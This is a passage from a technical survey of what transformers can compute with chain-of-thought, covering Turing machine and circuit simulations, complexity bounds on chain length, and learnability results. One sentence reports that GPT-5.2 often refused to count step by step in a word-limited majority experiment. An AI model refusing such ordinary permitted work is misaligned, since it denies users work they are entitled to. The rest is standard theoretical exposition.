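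Attention can compute this score because the score is the dot product of a query and a key. Multiplying out the square gives −2npos² + 4·npos·posⱼ − 2posⱼ² − 1/j, which is the dot product of the query (−npos², npos, −1, −1) and the key (2, 4posⱼ, 2posⱼ², 1/j).

The feed-forward part then looks up the right row of the transition table, which it can do with one unit for each row. The unit for "state A, symbol 1" computes max(0, u + v − 1), where u is 1 if the state is A and v is 1 if the symbol is 1. The result is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The feed-forward part's second matrix turns the active unit into the new token.

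### Adding one to seven

The following machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the last digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1.

| State | Symbol read | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | carry | 0 | −1 |
| carry | 0 or blank | done | 1 | 0 |
| done | 0 or 1 | done | the same | 0 |

If the input is 111, which is 7 in binary, the first four tokens are (carry, blank, +1), (carry, 1, +1), (carry, 1, +1) and (carry, 1, 0), which write to cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. The fourth has move 0 so that the tape head starts on the last digit. In Joshi and colleagues' encoding, the head would start one cell further right. The transformer then writes these six tokens.

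| New token | Tape head at cell | Token with the highest score | Score | Symbol read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | −1/4 | 1 | (carry, 0, −1) |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −1/3 | 1 | (carry, 0, −1) |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | −1/2 | 1 | (carry, 0, −1) |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 | blank | (done, 1, 0) |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | −1/8 | 1 | (done, 1, 0) |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −1/9 | 1 | (done, 1, 0) |

The moves before token 6 are +1, +1, +1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.4, the average for the start token is 0.2, and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so the tape head is at cell 2. The scores of tokens 1 to 5 are −1, −2.5, −0.33, −2.25 and −2.2. Token 3 has the highest score, and its symbol is 1.

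Before token 10, tokens 1, 8 and 9 have all written to cell 0, with scores of −1, −1/8 and −1/9. Token 9 has the highest score, so the transformer uses the latest record. Token 1's record would give the wrong symbol, because token 8 has replaced the blank that token 1 wrote. Cells 0 to 3 now contain 1000, which is 8 in binary.

This is consistent with the limits on a single pass, because the long sequence of dependent operations is spread over many passes. Each pass only has to add up some moves, look up one earlier token and consult a fixed table, all of which constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do.

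Earlier authors had started from the transformer and made it simulate a Turing machine. Joshi and colleagues instead started by looking for a simple class of predictors that could express every short program, and found that the lookup it needed was a form of attention. They think the lookup is unavoidable, but the predictor could avoid the averaging by writing out the position of the tape head in binary, which takes several tokens per step. For a machine that runs for T steps, the network's size and depth would then grow like log T. A similar predictor could simulate a computer with random access memory, which can jump straight to any address.

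### The layer-norm hash

The score above needs exact squares and an exact division, which a feed-forward block of fixed size can only approximate. It also needs numbers that grow as the text gets longer, but layer normalization in real transformers rescales each vector to a fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution uses layer normalization itself.

After the averaging step, a token i whose tape head is at cell x has the two numbers x/i and 1/i. Another token j that wrote to the same cell has x/j and 1/j. The numbers differ, but the pairs (x/i, 1/i) and (x/j, 1/j) point in the same direction and differ only in length. Normalization removes the length. Merrill and Sabharwal define the layer-norm hash φ(a, b) as the vector (a, b, −a, −b) rescaled to length 1. The two negated entries make the mean zero, so the other part of layer normalization, which subtracts the mean, has no effect. For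 every i,

φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

and the right-hand side depends only on the cell x.

In the example, the tape head is at cell 2 after token 5, which gives the pair (0.4, 0.2). Token 3 wrote to cell 2 and has the pair (0.667, 0.333). Both pairs have the hash (0.632, 0.316, −0.632, −0.316).

To compare two cells q and k, attention takes the dot product of their hashes, which is

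(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise, because setting it to 1 and simplifying gives (q − k)² = 0. The tokens that wrote to the right cell therefore get the highest score, and the network never has to divide by 1/i.

Higher-numbered cells are harder to tell apart. The dot product is 0.990 for cells 2 and 3, but about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³ for cells 999 and 1,000. The gap between cell x's score with itself and its score with its nearest neighbors is about 1/(2x⁴). Telling these scores apart takes about 4 log₂ x bits, or roughly 41 bits at cell 1,000, which is still within log precision.

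The attention also has to prefer the latest write, so Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a penalty that shrinks as j grows. The penalty must be smaller than the gap, or the attention might choose a recent write to a neighboring cell. They start from 1/j, which is too large, and take differences. For example, 1/(j − 1) − 1/j equals 1/(j(j − 1)), which is much smaller. After three rounds of differences and a division by 100, the penalty for j ≥ 5 is based on

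0.06 / (j(j − 1)(j − 2)(j − 3))

This is small enough because the tape head moves only one cell at a time, so it cannot reach cell x before step x. By then the penalty is smaller than the gap.

If no token has written to the cell, attention still returns a value, since its weights must add up to 1. The network therefore retrieves both a symbol and the hash of the cell where that symbol was written. If this hash differs from the hash of the current cell, the network treats the current cell as blank.

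With this method, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine that runs for polynomially many steps, using one token per step and one more for each symbol of output. The machine may have several tapes, because one token can record the changes on all of them. The weights are the same for every input length, and the transformer needs no position embeddings. However, the proof assumes that attention averages the tokens with the highest score and that a token cannot attend to itself. It also assumes that each layer can select part of its input vector before normalizing, which standard transformers don't do.

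### One gate per token

Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead of Turing machines. They number the gates so that each gate comes after the gates that feed it, and the chain lists the gates' outputs in that order.

One example in the paper is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. Tokens 1 and 2 are the inputs, gate 3 computes NOT of token 1, and gate 4 computes AND of tokens 2 and 3. If the input is 0 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The position embeddings encode the wiring. The embedding of position 2 specifies that token 3 is NOT of token 1, and the embedding of position 3 specifies that token 4 is AND of tokens 2 and 3. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs, and the feed-forward part applies the gate. For a circuit with T gates, the transformer writes T tokens.

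The circuit can be far deeper than the network because each value the transformer writes out is fed back into the first layer, so all the layers are available again to compute the next gate. Li and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model wrote only dots, one for each token the chain of thought would have had, and did no better than when it answered directly. Like blank tokens, the dots don't carry intermediate results back to the first layer.

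This construction works even if each number has only a constant number of bits. The gate labels get longer as the circuit grows, but the network can spread their binary digits over the entries of a vector whose length grows like log n. At constant precision, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, but with polynomially many written steps the same kind of transformer can solve every problem in P/poly. This gain doesn't depend on a conjecture, since the cup problem is in P/poly but not in AC0.

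The disadvantage is that the circuit changes with the input length, so each length needs its own position embeddings and therefore its own transformer. This is why the result gives P/poly and not P. The Turing machine simulation uses one set of weights for all lengths, which is closer to what people mean by running an algorithm. It also takes slightly fewer steps, because converting a machine that runs for T steps into a circuit takes about T log T gates.

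### From one machine to every machine

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute every function a Turing machine can. A transformer can therefore be Turing-complete only if the chain of steps it writes has no preset length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that these transformers stop when they write a special token, which may never happen.

In 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published an influential proof that transformers are Turing-complete. They used an older design, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. They also left out layer normalization, used a nonstandard attention score, and put the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² into the position embeddings. Their model allows unlimited precision, but the construction needs only about log(n + t) bits per number to run t steps on an input of length n, as Qiu, Xu and colleagues note in *Ask, and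 it shall be given* (2024). Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result under arbitrary precision, which is therefore somewhat misleading.

In that proof and in Merrill and Sabharwal's, the transition table is in the weights, so each algorithm gets its own transformer. In practice, people use one language model with many prompts. Qiu and colleagues built a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. The programs are for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, and have instructions such as "move left on A", "write 1 on B" and "jump to another instruction if the cell on A contains 1". Programs can be arbitrarily long but the alphabet is fixed at 23 tokens, so a jump is written as a row of plus or minus signs, one for each instruction to skip.

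As the transformer executes the program, it writes each instruction into the chain. From this record it reconstructs its place in the program and the contents of both tapes. A Turing machine with two tapes and K working states becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions. If the original machine has at most two tapes, the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps it takes. If it has more, the number of tokens is larger by at most a logarithmic factor.

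Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that older theorems, including that of Pérez and colleagues, could be used to prove that such a transformer exists. They contribute an explicit and efficient construction. It uses machine code as prompts and hand-designed weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained model would follow a program written in English.

### An existing model as a universal computer

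Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, studied a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They started from a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. A universal machine can simulate any other machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. They converted the 15-state machine into a Lag system, a type of rewriting system that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, appends the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

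The resulting system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on only two symbols. A single system prompt, a fixed text placed before every request, contains all the rules. When tested on each of the 2,027 possible pairs, the model gave the correct output every time. Decoding was greedy and the random seeds were fixed, so these checks should cover every step of every computation.

The result depends on an unusual way of generating text. The model's input is only the system prompt and two symbols at a time. Its output is added to the end of a string that may be far longer than its context window, and the window moves forward by one symbol. For 16 of the rules, the model must output two symbols instead of one. Without those rules the string could never get longer, and the system could compute only what a Turing machine can compute without leaving the cells of its input.

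Much of the computational power here comes from the outer loop. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a lookup table can replace the language model, because a predictor that looks at only a few symbols is universal under the same decoding. They show only that Gemini can apply 2,027 rules without a mistake. The simulation is also extremely slow. For a string of n symbols, moving the simulated tape head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, but moving it one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

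### Ordinary softmax attention

The Turing machine simulations with hand-designed weights described so far use hard attention, but softmax gives every token some weight. In the example, tokens 8 and 9 have scores of −1/8 and −1/9, a difference of about 0.014. Softmax would give the later token only 1.4% more weight than the earlier one, so the network would read a mixture of both. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would help only for short texts, because the difference between neighboring tokens' scores shrinks like 1/j².

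Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which has a few whole-number counters instead of a tape. The machine can add fixed amounts to the counters and test whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

Counters suit softmax attention because their values don't depend on the order of past events. If each token records whether it raised or lowered a counter by 1, the counter's value is the number of raising tokens minus the number of lowering tokens. Attention spread evenly over the text can check whether the counter is zero by comparing the fraction of tokens of each kind, since the fractions are equal exactly when the counts are equal.

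Without position information, this method works for inputs made up of a single repeated letter, or of blocks of repeated letters in a fixed order. It fails for some simple tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, which depend on letter positions. Jiang and colleagues therefore add relative position encodings, which adjust attention between two tokens according to their relative position. The transformer can then convert any input into a number and load that number into a counter, which makes it Turing-complete for all inputs.

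The transformers in these proofs are still idealized in two ways. They multiply attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the text, so that attention can stay focused as the text grows, and some of their feed-forward units jump from 0 to 1. For any fixed length, a continuous unit can approximate this jump as closely as necessary.

Counter machines are also very slow at simulating tapes. A tape of 40 binary digits becomes a number of up to about 10¹², and a machine that changes its counters by fixed amounts needs steps proportional to that number just to halve it. The proof therefore shows what softmax transformers can compute in principle, but it doesn't achieve the one token per step of the hard-attention constructions.

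| Result | Where the program is | Attention | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic | Weights | Hard, with a nonstandard score | Unlimited in the model, logarithmic in practice |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Weights | Average over the highest scores | Logarithmic |
| Qiu and colleagues | Prompt | Average over the highest scores | Logarithmic |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Prompt | As in the existing model | As in the existing model |
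| Jiang and colleagues | Weights | Softmax, with scores multiplied by log n | Logarithmic, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta |

### Unlimited text, growing numbers and no mistakes

All of these proofs assume that the text can grow without limit. With one token per step, a context window of 256,000 tokens has room for fewer than 256,000 steps of a Turing machine, and each step does very little. A model with a fixed window and fixed precision has finitely many possible states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton. A laptop is too, and we still say it can run general algorithms, but it can carry out billions of steps per second and has far more memory than a context window. The system of Schuurmans and colleagues avoids the window's limit by keeping its memory outside the window, but it still needs a string that can grow forever.

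Most of the proofs also let numerical precision grow with the length of the text. With fixed precision, the layer-norm hash eventually can't tell neighboring cells apart. The standard 16-bit floating-point format represents numbers near 1 in steps of about 0.0005, so rounding makes neighboring cells look identical from about cell 8 onward. This happens at about cell 65 with 32-bit numbers and at nearly cell 10,000 with 64-bit numbers. These estimates count only the rounding of the final score, so the real limits would be lower.

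Other constructions need less precision but a larger network. In Li and colleagues' circuit simulation, the vectors have to grow longer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) simulates Turing machines with hard-attention transformers whose weights each take one of only three values. The length of the chain is still proportional to the running time plus the length of the input, but the network's depth and width grow like the logarithm of the longest running time allowed. Some such growth is unavoidable if the network has to tell n positions apart, because n different labels take at least log₂ n bits.

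Finally, the simulations assume that every token is correct. The tape head's position is the sum of all previous moves, so a single wrong move shifts every later read and write. If the transformer in the example had written −1 instead of 0 as the move in token 8, the tape head would have ended up at cell −1 and read a blank, for which the transition table has no rule in the state "done".

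## How many written steps does a problem need?

A transformer that simulates a Turing machine writes about one token per step, so a problem that a machine solves in t steps needs a chain of at most about t tokens. The problem may need far fewer, because each pass over the text does many computations in parallel. A single attention head can check whether n bits are all 1, while a Turing machine needs n steps to read them. Theorists therefore treat chain length as a separate resource, like time or memory, and ask how much each problem requires.

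### Chain length, time and memory

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t) for the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of n tokens. TIME(t) and SPACE(s) are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of steps proportional to t(n), or with an amount of tape proportional to s(n). They are related as follows:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME((t² + n²) × a power of log(t + n))

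CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The inclusion on the left holds because a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per machine step. The two upper bounds come from the opposite simulation, in which a Turing machine runs the transformer.

To run it quickly, the machine keeps a list of all the keys and values so far. For each new token, it computes a query, compares it with every key in the list and adds the weighted values to a running total. With n input tokens and t written ones, it does this n + t times on a list of at most n + t entries, so it makes at most (n + t)² ≤ 2(n² + t²) comparisons. For 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 written ones, each attention head requires 1 + 2 + … + 2,000 = 2,001,000 comparisons. The square comes from attention, since every token attends to all the earlier ones. The power of the logarithm covers the arithmetic on numbers with about log(n +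 t) bits.

To save memory, the machine stores only the written tokens. It computes each pass from scratch, which takes logarithmic memory because a single pass is in TC0, which is contained in L. Then it erases its work, appends the new token and starts the next pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal argued that nobody could improve the left inclusion or the memory bound by much more than a factor of log t without a major advance in complexity theory. Ryan Williams made such an advance in 2025 by proving that any problem a Turing machine can solve in t steps can be solved with memory proportional to √(t log t), so their argument no longer rules out much better bounds.

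### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

A chain whose length grows like log n adds little. The memory bound places such chains in L, and Li and colleagues lowered this to TC0, which also contains everything a single pass can do. If tokens come from an alphabet of A symbols, the number of possible chains of log₂ n tokens is A^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ A), a polynomial in n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the transformer would write each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. For n = 1,024 and two symbols, a chain of ten tokens gives 1,024 candidates. A chain of (log₂ n)² = 100 tokens would give 2¹⁰⁰, so the argument fails at that length.

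A transformer can solve the cup problem with logarithmically many extra layers, but not with logarithmically many extra tokens unless TC0 = NC1. A layer updates the vectors at all positions, whereas a written token carries only log₂ A bits into the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain would help.

A linear chain is much more useful. It lets a model simulate any finite automaton with n + 1 tokens, one for the state after each input symbol and one for the decision to accept or reject. The model can therefore recognize every regular language, since these are the languages finite automata recognize. It can also do everything a Turing machine can do in linear time. But the memory bound limits linear chains to problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to n. All of these are context-sensitive languages, which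 are defined by grammars whose rules never shorten a string.

The context-free languages, such as the language of all correctly nested strings of brackets, lie between these two classes. Linear chains can handle many of them, but can handle all of them only if a machine can parse each one in roughly n² steps. The best parsing algorithm that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

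With polynomially long chains, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The lower and upper bounds meet because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Polynomially long chains can still be impractical, though. For an algorithm that takes n³ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would lead to a chain of a billion tokens.

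### More steps solve more problems

These inclusions leave open whether a longer chain always helps. Perhaps every problem that a transformer can solve with n^1.5 tokens also has some clever chain of n tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, ruled this out. They proved that for every ε > 0 and every reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)).

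Some problem is therefore solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with n, or even a million times n. The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture.

Turing machines have had a similar theorem since 1965, the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns. Its proof constructs a machine that simulates every machine with a smaller budget and gives the opposite answer, so that it differs from all of them. Le and colleagues found this approach awkward for transformers, because there is no natural way for one transformer to read a description of another and run it. They instead transferred the theorem from Turing machines, using the inclusions in both directions. For t of at least n,

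CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊊ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

Hence a transformer can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. These exponents are loose, and with the sharper bound of about t², the same argument would show that t^2.01 tokens can do more than t. The argument can't bring the exponent below 2, because simulating t tokens of the transformer on a Turing machine takes about t² steps.

A technique called padding removes this limit. Suppose that writing n tokens were enough to solve every problem that can be solved by writing n^1.5 tokens. If a transformer can solve some problem by writing n² tokens, we can pad each input to that problem with n^(4/3) meaningless stars. An input of 1,000 tokens gets 10,000 stars, making it 11,000 tokens long. The transformer still solves the padded problem by writing 1,000² = 1,000,000 tokens, which is now less than 11,000^1.5, or about 1,150,000. By assumption,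 some transformer can then solve the padded problem by writing only about 11,000 tokens.

To solve the original problem, a transformer can write the 10,000 stars itself and then continue in the same way. This takes about 21,000 tokens, which is less than 1,000^1.5 ≈ 31,600. So n^1.5 tokens are enough for every problem solvable with n² tokens, and by the assumption, n tokens are enough too.

Repeating the argument extends this from n² to n³, then to n⁵ and n⁹, because the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 doubles each time. But a predictor can provably do more with n⁹ tokens than with n, so the assumption must be false. Starting from n^1.01, the proof takes ten doublings instead of four.

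Most of the technical work is in making transformers handle the stars. Stars in the input would normally affect the attention averages, so Le and colleagues block them with very large negative scores. The transformer must also copy the vector at the last real token to the last star, or the first token it writes will be wrong.

Padding can only make inputs longer, so the theorem does not cover chains shorter than n. It is also unknown whether increasing the budget by just a power of log n would solve more problems.

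### Lower bounds for particular problems

The hierarchy theorem shows that problems with long minimal chains exist, but it doesn't identify a familiar one. It is hard to derive a minimum chain length from a minimum running time, because complexity theorists have proved almost no unconditional lower bounds on running time that grow faster than n for specific problems in P. Researchers have made more progress by restricting the model's attention mechanism.

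*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers in which each head attends to a single position need a chain of length at least proportional to n to compute the parity of n bits. A chain that gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on takes n steps, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

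This needs a proof, even though every bit matters and each head reads only one position, because the position a head picks can depend on the whole input. That is how one head can check n bits for a 0. The proof therefore fixes some input bits to draw the heads' attention away from the others. Using random restrictions, a method from circuit theory, Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a small fraction of the bits can make every vector in the network depend on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. Fixing a constant number of further bits then determines the first written token, and each later token can be determined the same way. If the chain is much shorter than n, this determines the whole chain and the answer while many input bits are still free. For parity that is impossible, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer.

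In this model, a transformer recognizing a regular language needs either no chain at all or a chain at least proportional to n. The cup problem requires a chain at least proportional to n, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

Amiri and colleagues also proved linear lower bounds for finding the median of n numbers and for computing the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers. For multiplication, the schoolbook method would take about n² tokens, but they constructed a chain of about n log n tokens using the Fourier transform. Both problems are in TC0, so a problem can be easy for parallel circuits and still require a long chain in this model.

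Deciding whether one-way roads lead from one point to another takes a minimum number of tokens proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of roads and |V| the number of points. With 1,000 points and 5,000 roads, the formula gives about 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 tokens. The input is about 100,000 bits long, because each road consists of two ten-bit labels, so the minimum is again proportional to the length of the input. With 100,000 points and a million roads, the formula gives about 17 million tokens. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, so the true minimum could be several times smaller or larger than these figures.

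A constant factor can matter in practice. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits and kept only every kth step of the chain. The models succeeded for k up to about 3. Replacing the steps with dots helped much less. In this model, a chain of dots for parity would have to be longer than any polynomial in n.

These bounds concern the worst input of each length. They don't automatically apply to softmax attention, which can compute parity in two layers without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues respond that trained transformers consistently struggle to learn such solutions for long inputs, and they leave open whether a more realistic model allows chains that are both short and learnable.

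### Limited bandwidth

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, limit how much information can move through the text, using a model called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). If the text is cut in two, a BAPO can use everything after the cut to produce the next token. From before the cut, it gets only a summary of *a* bits, which cannot depend on what comes after, and up to *b* tokens, which it can choose based on what comes after. The output must be correct wherever the cut falls, and the computation is otherwise unrestricted.

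Parity is easy for a BAPO because a one-bit summary can give the parity of everything before the cut. Majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros) is hard because the summary would have to contain a count. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that for constant a and b, the chain for majority must be at least proportional to n. The proof uses more than 2ᵃ different beginnings, so two of them must have the same a-bit summary. It also fills the positions that the BAPO would look up with tokens that both beginnings share. The BAPO then writes the same chain and the same answer for both, although the correct answers differ. Each step of the chain can look up b more tokens, so the proof works only when the input is long enough to hold the shared tokens for every step.

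This proof gives explicit numbers. The chain must have at least m tokens if the input has

2^(2a+2) · b · m + 2^(a+1) + 2 tokens.

For a = b = 1, this is 16m + 6, so an input of 16,006 bits requires at least 1,000 written tokens. For a = b = 4, the proof guarantees 1,000 tokens only once the input reaches about 4.1 million bits. The bound is linear in both cases, but it weakens quickly as the bandwidth increases.

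The table below compares the results and omits constant factors. In the triple problem, a BAPO must decide whether two numbers in a list and the last number add up to zero modulo some fixed number.

| Problem | Model | Tokens needed | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Hard attention | n | n |
| Product of two n-bit numbers | Hard attention | n | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | Hard attention | n | n |
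| Road network | Hard attention | \|E\| log \|V\| | \|E\| log \|V\| |
| Majority of n bits | BAPO | n | n log n |
| Triples in a list of n numbers | BAPO | n | n |
| Road network, with one token per road | BAPO | \|E\| | \|V\|² |

The upper bounds for BAPOs need an extra condition, so Tomlinson and colleagues require that a BAPO with the same limits also be able to compute the summary. Without this condition, a BAPO could solve any problem, even one that no algorithm can solve, by writing out a second copy of the input. Wherever the cut falls, one side would then contain a complete copy, and unlimited computation on that side would produce the answer.

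Some hard problems need only short chains. If each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, a BAPO can't follow k of these pointers in a single step when k grows with the length of the list. It can follow them with a chain of k tokens, however long the list is. For example, 1,000 tokens are enough to follow 1,000 pointers through a list of a million entries.

The BAPO bounds rest on the hypothesis that language models can reliably pass only a little information across the text, so whether the bounds apply to real models is an empirical question. They don't hold for all transformers, because an attention head with log precision can solve majority in one pass by averaging the bits.

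Tomlinson and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triples and road networks, using sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 instances per size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 soon did no better than guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning, it was almost always correct, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triples at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On three problems that are easy for a BAPO, token use was far lower and often leveled off.

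The models may write linearly more reasoning as problems grow even when they don't need to, so the tests with word limits are more informative. When GPT-5.2 had to write its reasoning in 50 or 100 words, its accuracy on triples and road networks fell as the problems got larger. With 200 words it was nearly perfect even at size 101, so its usual reasoning was much longer than necessary. Majority gave no clear result in this test because the model often refused to count step by step. *Ceiling of a Task* also reports that a reasoning chain of bounded length helps open-weight models less as the input grows.

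### Memory and summaries

A model never erases tokens from an ordinary chain, so an algorithm that needs only a thousand cells of memory but runs for a million steps produces a million tokens, all of which must stay in the context window. The computation attention requires also grows with the square of the chain's length.

In a summarized chain, the model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary and then continues from the summary alone. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* proves that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine. The summary contains the machine's tape, state and head position. If the machine uses s cells and takes t steps on an input of n symbols, the length of each segment is proportional to s, and the total length of all segments is proportional to t + n.

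How often the model writes a summary affects the amount of computation. Suppose s = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, and that a summary takes one token per cell. A summary after every step would bring the total to about a billion tokens. With one summary every 1,000 steps, the summaries add only a million tokens, and each segment needs room for about 3,000 tokens to hold the old summary, 1,000 steps and the new summary. Attention then makes about 4.5 billion comparisons per head across all segments, compared with 500 billion for a single chain of a million tokens.

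Summaries also allow a smaller network, whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory used, not of the running time. A window of polynomial size is therefore enough for any problem solvable in polynomial memory, although the total number of tokens may be exponential.

The proof covers softmax attention with rounding. All values inside the network are meant to be −1, 0 or 1, and extra feed-forward layers correct errors of up to a quarter. According to the paper's estimates, the 16-bit format bfloat16 would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

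The paper also describes experiments with small transformers trained to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm. Six-layer models with summaries learned the algorithm well, but those with ordinary chains did poorly on long searches, even after training on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while using 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference, which supports the paper's emphasis on network size over precision.

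A larger model that uses summaries was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which require between one and nine million tokens each. Sudoku suits this method because harder puzzles take more steps but no more memory, so the same segment length works for all puzzles.

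## Why can even a linear predictor learn any efficiently computable function?

A linear predictor can learn any efficiently computable function when its training texts show every intermediate step, because the steps split one hard learning problem into many easy ones. Malach proved this in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). The Turing machine and circuit simulations described so far use transformer weights set by hand. Malach's theorem also covers training, and it applies to a predictor without attention or hidden layers.

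A linear predictor gives every possible next token a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text so far, and outputs the token with the highest score. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, this amounts to a threshold rule. The predictor outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise, where x₁, x₂, … are the tokens so far. Training sets the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b. Efficient methods for training such rules go back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron algorithm of 1958.

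### XOR in two steps

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made it a famous example of what a threshold rule cannot compute. Such a rule outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 0 for the input 00, so b < 0. It must output 1 for 10 and 01, so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. The rule therefore outputs 1 for the input 11, where the correct answer is 0.

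A linear predictor can compute XOR if it writes one intermediate token t first. In the rules below, a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

t = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5]

answer = [x₁ + x₂ − 2t ≥ 0.5]

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | t | x₁ + x₂ − 2t | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

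Each rule is linear in its input tokens, but their composition is nonlinear because the predictor must convert the first sum to a 0 or a 1 before outputting it. If it output the sum itself, the second rule would still be a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, which cannot work.

### One threshold gate per token

The same method works for any linear threshold circuit, whose gates each apply a threshold rule to their inputs. These include all circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates, since x₁ AND x₂ is [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5], x₁ OR x₂ is [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5], and NOT x₁ is [−x₁ ≥ −0.5].

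Malach proved that if a threshold circuit with T gates computes a function, a linear predictor can compute it in T steps. As in Li and colleagues' circuit simulation, the predictor outputs the value of one gate per token. Their transformers need attention to fetch a gate's inputs, but the linear predictor uses the gate itself as the rule for that step, with zero weight on every token that isn't one of the gate's inputs.

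For inputs of a given length, every polynomial-time Turing machine has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size. A linear predictor can therefore compute every function in P with a polynomially long chain.

### Learning each position separately

To define learnability, Malach considers inputs x of n tokens, each followed by a chain z of T tokens. The examples are realizable by a class of predictors if one of its predictors always gives the correct next token. The class is autoregressively learnable if some algorithm, given m(ε, δ) examples from any distribution of realizable examples, finds a predictor with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Joshi and colleagues use a similar definition, but they count only a mistake in the final answer as an error, while Malach counts a mistake in any of the T tokens.

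Malach lets the predictor use a different rule at each position, so h₁ predicts the first token of the chain, h₂ the second, and so on. Each training text then provides one ordinary classification example for each position t, with everything before t as the input and the token at t as the label.

In the XOR example, the four possible texts are 0000, 0101, 1001 and 1110, each made up of x₁, x₂, t and the answer. To predict t, the learner needs a rule for AND, which is easy to find. To predict the answer, it needs weights for x₁, x₂ and t that satisfy

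b < 0, w₂ + b ≥ 0, w₁ + b ≥ 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + b < 0.

The new weight w₃ removes the contradiction, because the last inequality holds when w₃ is negative enough. Linear programming solves large systems of such inequalities efficiently. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also works if the correct rule separates the examples by a large enough margin.

Suppose that m(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn the rule for a single position. Malach's reduction then learns the whole chain from

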